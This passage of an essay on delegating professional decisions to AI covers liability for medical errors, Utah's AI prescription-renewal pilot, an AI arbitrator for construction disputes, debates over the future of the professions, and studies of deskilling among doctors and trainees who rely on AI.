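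This works well for invented cases, since any lawyer can look up whether a decision exists. A doctor often can't check a prediction about a coma that way. In a negligence claim, a court would ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have acted as she did. If she ignored sedatives and kidney failure that were plainly recorded in the chart, she is likely to lose. If no competent doctor could have noticed the error, she may well win, and the family would have to sue the hospital or the developer instead.

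Liability can also encourage doctors to do what other doctors do, which may not be best for the patient. When few doctors use a system, a doctor who follows its unusual advice takes a legal risk because she departs from normal practice. Once most doctors use it, she takes a legal risk if she rejects its advice.

Holding the developer liable avoids some of this. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that extends strict liability for defective products to software, although an injured person must show that the product was defective. The directive improves the family's chances of compensation and gives developers a reason to test for weaknesses such as the one in patients with kidney failure. But it doesn't require anyone to have made the decision about this patient or to be able to explain it. Of the three techniques, liability therefore interferes least with handing decisions to machines.

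### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has deliberately begun to hand a medical decision to an AI system. In a pilot announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first American programme in which an AI system can "legally participate" in such decisions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

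The system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that a licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug and that each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients and that it has a procedure for escalating cases automatically. The pilot therefore starts with human approval and is meant to become autonomous.

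Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months of the pilot, when physicians were still reviewing every decision. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 100 requests, it proposed six or seven renewals that a physician would not have approved. Some may have been harmless differences of opinion, but without the review, patients would have received the drugs.

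The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. They also saw the system's recommendation, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The results measure agreement with doctors rather than patient outcomes, as did the early evaluation of MYCIN. Utah has started an independent review.

Even a perfect record over the first 250 patients would not prove much about rare dangers. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm the patient. The chance that 250 renewals include no such case is

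0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78,

so the reviewers would most likely see nothing wrong. To detect a danger that rare, Utah would have to keep checking samples and following up patients long after the physicians stopped approving each renewal.

The system's safety also depends on what patient information it can access. A diabetes drug that was safe when a doctor prescribed it may become dangerous if the patient's kidneys fail, and the patient may not know or may forget to mention it. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. It compared the system with ordinary practice, where doctors also renew prescriptions on limited information. The comparison is fair, as Chiao's argument about hurried judges would suggest, but it is also a reason to give both doctors and machines better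 records.

*Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* (ACDIS) mentions that Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state's AI office about the pilot in April. By July the board wanted the pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The board can discipline a doctor who prescribes badly, but software has no licence to take away. The state has another form of control, since it grants waivers like the pilot's for only one to three years.

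As long as physicians approve each renewal, a harmed patient can bring an ordinary claim against the physician or Doctronic. Once physicians stop approving each one, no doctor will have made the decision, and the obvious defendant will be Doctronic. The patient may be no worse off financially, since a company can pay damages as well as a doctor can. But no doctor will be able to tell her why the drug still seemed right for her, and she will get an explanation only if Doctronic can reconstruct the system's reasons.

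Utah lets a machine gain authority by performing well, which Illinois does not allow in therapy. For routine renewals, Utah's approach seems better in principle, because patients mainly want the right drug promptly and renewing a prescription does not involve judging them. But the approach depends on good evidence, and five months of reviews by the company's own doctors are weak grounds for removing those doctors.

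### An AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs a private alternative to the courts. Since November 2025, it has let the two sides in a construction dispute choose an AI arbitrator if the case rests on documents alone and both opt in (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The system analyses their submissions and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. The AAA says in a fact sheet (2025) that the AI does not decide cases on its own.

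The same sheet advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%. It dates from October 2025, before the service opened, so these figures cannot come from cases the service has completed. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that the system had not issued an award by March 2026. One reason may be that both sides must agree to use it, and a party that expects to benefit from delay has little incentive to choose a faster process.

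Machine arbitration between two companies is much easier to defend than machine sentencing because both companies consent to it. The dispute is also about money, and an award does not condemn anyone as a sentence does. If the companies accept a few more errors in return for a cheaper decision, they are mostly risking their own money.

The human arbitrator's review matters because errors in an award are hard to correct afterwards. American law generally protects arbitrators from being sued over their awards, and courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, which usually do not include factual errors. A builder who loses because the system misread an invoice may therefore have no one to sue and no real appeal. The arbitrator who signs the award is the builder's main protection against such an error, but only if she reads the invoice herself.

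## How professional roles change as systems improve

Laws that reserve decisions for doctors or therapists rest on the assumption that those professions will continue in roughly their present form. Susskind and Susskind doubt that they will. In their account, professions exist because no one can know everything. People who cannot treat their own pneumonia or draft their own wills need someone who can. Under what the Susskinds call a "grand bargain", society therefore lets doctors, lawyers and other professionals provide certain services, often exclusively, and trusts them in return to look after the knowledge those services require.

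The Susskinds think the professions now keep their side of this bargain badly. Most people cannot afford a first-rate lawyer or doctor, and much professional work is too obscure for clients to understand. If the bargain was only a way to supply scarce expertise, society has little reason to keep it once machines can supply it better and more cheaply.

### Splitting up professional work

According to the Susskinds, a job consists of many tasks and machines take them over one at a time, so it is misleading to picture a robot doctor replacing a human one. Once separated, many of these tasks turn out to be fairly routine. J.P. Morgan's program COIN scans loan agreements in seconds, work that reportedly used to take lawyers about 360,000 hours a year. The lawyers who read those agreements have not necessarily lost their jobs, but they now have to do other work.

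The Susskinds describe two possible futures. In the first, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the second, machines take over a growing share of the work, either alone or with the help of people whose jobs don't much resemble those of today's doctors and lawyers. The Susskinds expect both to happen together for some time, with professionals moving into new roles, such as data scientist or process analyst, instead of becoming unemployed in large numbers. In the long run they expect the second future to dominate.

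They also list six ways of supplying expertise that could replace the traditional professions.

| Model | How people get help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Networked experts | Professionals work flexibly through online platforms | Doctor on Demand |
| Para-professional | Less expert people use technology to do experts' work | A nurse with a system that diagnoses skin cancer |
| Knowledge engineering | Experts' knowledge goes into a system that anyone can use | Online tax software |
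| Communities of experience | People who have had the same problem advise each other | PatientsLikeMe, a network of patients |
| Embedded knowledge | The rules are part of the system, so nobody can break them | A solitaire app that sends an illegal card back |
| Machine-generated | Machines produce and share expertise without human involvement | A system that advises patients with no expert behind it |

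There is some evidence for the para-professional model. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), 81 orthopaedic physicians assessed cases alone and then, a month later, assessed them again with the output of an AI system called OrthoPilot. The three experience groups averaged between 56.2% and 65.4% alone and between 72.7% and 76.0% with the system, so the gap between the groups shrank from about nine percentage points to about three. Having seen the cases before may explain part of the improvement. Because all the participants were doctors, the result is better evidence that a junior doctor could do a senior doctor's work than that a nurse could.

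The models differ in whom a client can ask for reasons. A patient can question a nurse who uses a diagnostic system, although the nurse may understand the diagnosis less well than a doctor would. A fellow patient who recommends a drug online has no professional duty to explain why. With embedded knowledge, people may not realise there is anything to question. If a hospital's ordering software has no option for a third week on a ventilator, someone has already decided against it, and perhaps nobody on the ward will notice.

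### What clients need besides expertise

The Susskinds write that our "primary need is only for a reliable outcome". Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, replies that this leaves out what distinguishes professions from other experts. Carpenters also know things that their customers don't, but nobody counts carpentry among the professions. Her argument goes roughly like this:

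1. People often need a lawyer or doctor when something, such as a murder charge or a grave illness, threatens their sense of who they are.
2. A professional can easily treat someone in this position like a child or an object, and so fail to treat her as a moral equal.
3. Professionals therefore have a responsibility to protect this equality as well as to give good advice.
4. So better and cheaper advice is not enough to justify replacing them with machines.

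This vulnerability is different from having a lot at stake. A climber may trust a mountain guide with her life, but the guide has little influence over how she sees herself. A man accused of murder may find that everyone now sees him only as a murderer, and a lawyer who plans his defence without listening to him makes this worse.

The Susskinds complain that the professions discourage people from helping to solve their own problems. Delacroix thinks this complaint is more serious than they realise, and she does not claim that professionals usually live up to their responsibility. The Susskinds also concede that automation might weaken the moral character of professional work, but consider this "a price worth paying" for wider access. Delacroix thinks society can avoid this loss if designers build systems that help professionals meet their responsibility to clients, so she would generally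 favour such systems over full automation.

Her reply is convincing for people who have a lawyer, but less so for people who can't afford one. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer is vulnerable too, and a free program that explains her rights may do more for her self-respect than a considerate lawyer she will never meet. Keeping a lawyer involved also means paying the lawyer, so access and the professional relationship probably still conflict to some extent. It also isn't obvious that clients always get more respect from a person, since a machine can answer the same question repeatedly without showing impatience.

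### Owning the risk

In an October 2026 commentary, physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argued that doctors should keep responsibility for choosing treatments. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at tasks such as diagnosing from written cases. But they say that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Guidelines come from trials, and many patients have illnesses or goals that the trial participants did not. Departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, they argue, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

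They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is to be accountable for decisions, which means owning their risk and answering for them. They add that clinicians truly own the risk only if they still reason about each decision and have a stake in the outcome.

The American Medical Association takes a similar position. Its *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* includes clinical judgement and patients' trust among five enduring responsibilities of physicians. According to Advisory Board (2026), the association says its objective is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". The association has an obvious interest in concluding that physicians will remain essential, so its reasons deserve the same scrutiny as a software company's.

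Professionals must reason about a case to be answerable for the decision, but they can be blamed for it even if they didn't. Like the Cigna doctors, a doctor who approves withdrawing treatment without thinking can still be to blame, but she has no reasons of her own to give the family.

It is harder to see why a doctor must have a stake in the outcome to be responsible for a decision. A doctor on her last shift before retirement, who is insured and will never see the family again, may have very little to lose, but she is still fully responsible for what she decides. Parsons and Rodman are more persuasive on how a stake affects judgement. Someone who must answer for a result weighs the options differently, and a doctor who expects to see the patient again will think about how to preserve their relationship if things go badly.

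A stake can also make a doctor careful about the wrong things. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's finding could lead to needless and possibly harmful care, but if she overrides it, she has to justify forgoing a biopsy and may be liable if the tool was right. In *When Medical AI Works Well*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026) points out that this pressure is lopsided, because a doctor who follows the AI can share responsibility for a bad outcome with the hospital and the vendor, while one who rejects its advice may look reckless.

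The endocrinologist therefore has a personal reason to order a biopsy she thinks her patient does not need. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking doctors for their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system.

### Whether answering can be a job

Parsons and Rodman's condition is harder to meet if the system reasons better than the clinician. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians at gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests with cost in mind, recommending treatments and managing chronic conditions. The last two are among the tasks Parsons and Rodman want people to keep. A doctor whose reasoning often leads her to overrule a better system will harm her patients, but if she never overrules it, her reasoning can look like a formality.

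But a doctor can reason about a decision without competing with the machine to find the best answer. She can check whether the system received the letter in which the man on the ventilator asked for a month's treatment, whether its proposal fits what he wanted, and whether she understands the argument for it well enough to defend it to his wife. She might agree with nearly every proposal and still make each decision her own, because she takes the system's advice, in Hills's sense, instead of deferring to it. If the system's reasons became too complicated for any doctor to follow, she could no longer do this, because she could explain why the hospital trusts the system but not why it was right about this man.

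At that point, a hospital might employ people to answer for the system. Some existing jobs are partly like this. A government minister answers to parliament for thousands of decisions by civil servants, and a senior doctor who was asleep at the time may answer for what a junior did. Neither reasoned about each case, but both can find out what happened and change how their staff work. A spokesperson who can do neither only passes on someone else's answer, and would become a moral crumple zone if the hospital also expected them to take the blame.

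Answering for decisions can be a job in itself, provided that whoever does it can inspect the system's records and suspend the system. Parsons and Rodman's condition is too strict for this role. It suits bedside care better, because the family wants to know about one man, and someone should have examined his case while he could still be saved. That person needs enough medical skill to recognise a bad proposal, which she may lose if she rarely uses it.

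### Deskilling among experienced doctors

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 on a survey in which 77% of American physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The centres switched the system on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.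 They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 after it.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, and busier endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) also considers this omission important, and adds that the detection rates were low compared with the American target, which is now 35%.

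*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main result. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

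With AI, the endoscopists at the Polish centres found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, more than they found without it in the same months but fewer than before the system arrived. Across all colonoscopies, with and without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% before the introduction to about 24% after it. The change in patients and workload could explain this fall too, but the figures do not clearly support an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, who said that AI still spots more cancers overall, so some people might not care whether doctors get worse without it.

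Newer studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. None of the differences was statistically significant. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre that also found no decline in unassisted detection. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved, though Okumura's team included developers of the AI system.

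The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the studies measured different things. In Poland, the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while in Norway they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the Polish endoscopists may have kept their skill but paid less attention on days when the system was off. The Norwegian experts also did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

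Skills seem to fade if people leave a task to a machine for long enough. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

*AI as Teammate* (2026) notes that the remedy, bringing back the practice that the machine displaced, is straightforward in principle. But if doctors do better work with the machine, patients seen on a practice day get worse care for the sake of future patients. Practising on simulated cases would avoid this, but it would be somewhat less realistic.

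### How juniors learn

Junior professionals may never develop the skills that experienced ones risk losing, because the basic tasks that teach those skills are often among the first that machines take over. A junior lawyer learns which clauses cause trouble by reading hundreds of loan agreements, and a junior doctor learns which details matter by taking patient histories. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study of accountants, told Scientific American that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience, and that the same goes for accounting and law.

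Researchers at Anthropic tested this concern by giving 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The group with the assistant did especially badly at diagnosing errors, which is the skill they would need to supervise a machine's code.

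*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that participants with AI help solved more of the first 12 problems than those without it. When they then had to work alone, they solved fewer problems than the others and gave up more often. The researchers ran a second experiment because more people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, which may have exaggerated the difference.

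The seven less experienced endoscopists in Norway also performed better with AI but did not clearly learn from it. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the system. The rate was 36.3% after the system was removed, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the endoscopists, they found almost no improvement over the starting rate, and no decline. Some of the endoscopists did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect.

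Some researchers call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". Cottingham (2026) describes three ways a team led by Nan Liu thinks this could happen to medical students. They may never learn to reason about a case because AI supplies the answers, may not learn when to trust those answers, and may stop noticing when they are unsure. Monnerat cautions in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct evidence that AI causes this in clinical trainees is still lacking. He adds that a system that asks students questions and gives them feedback may support their reasoning, unlike one that just gives them a diagnosis.

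Hospitals could require trainees to write down their own assessment before they see the machine's. This takes time, and hospitals often buy these systems to save time. Similarly, a law firm saves money by automating its juniors' work and can hope to hire senior lawyers trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be nobody to hire. The profession may therefore have to require training that no single employer wants to pay for. Under the grand bargain, professionals' expertise justifies their monopoly, and that justification would weaken if they stopped learning it.

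### From the first facts to the family

By late 2026, machines have taken over some of the work behind a decision about the man on the ventilator, mostly in its early stages. The first step is to gather and record the facts, and software can now listen to conversations between doctors and patients and draft the notes. Shull and Hahn (2025) report in *SWOT Analysis of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that such tools can cut the time doctors spend writing notes by more than 20% and their after-hours work by 30%.

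Next, someone has to interpret the scans and estimate his chances. Doctors do this with the help of tools such as the intensive-care scores and blood-clot software mentioned earlier, but they can still disagree with the results.

People still largely decide whether to continue treatment. Utah's pilot may soon let a machine renew prescriptions on its own, but that is very different from letting someone die. A doctor would normally also tell the man's wife. A language model could help the doctor prepare what to say, but the wife may want to know whether the doctor would have done the same for their own spouse.

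Law has changed in a similar order. Programs such as COIN read documents, and lawyers use language models for research and drafting, sometimes carelessly, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers cited invented cases. Many American criminal cases involve predictive risk scores, but judges still pass sentence and have to explain it. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator only drafts awards, which a human arbitrator then issues. These examples show which tasks machines do in some places, but not how many lawyers and courts use them.

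Handing an early step to software can also determine what happens in later ones. If the software that drafts the notes leaves out the man's letter, the doctor making the decision may never learn what he wanted. Delacroix describes a similar danger in law. Software can predict how courts will rule, and cases with a poor forecast are less likely to reach a judge. Yet the law often changes only after a series of lost cases has persuaded more and more people that it is wrong. If lawyers drop those cases because of a forecast, judges will still have the authority to change the law but fewer chances to use it.
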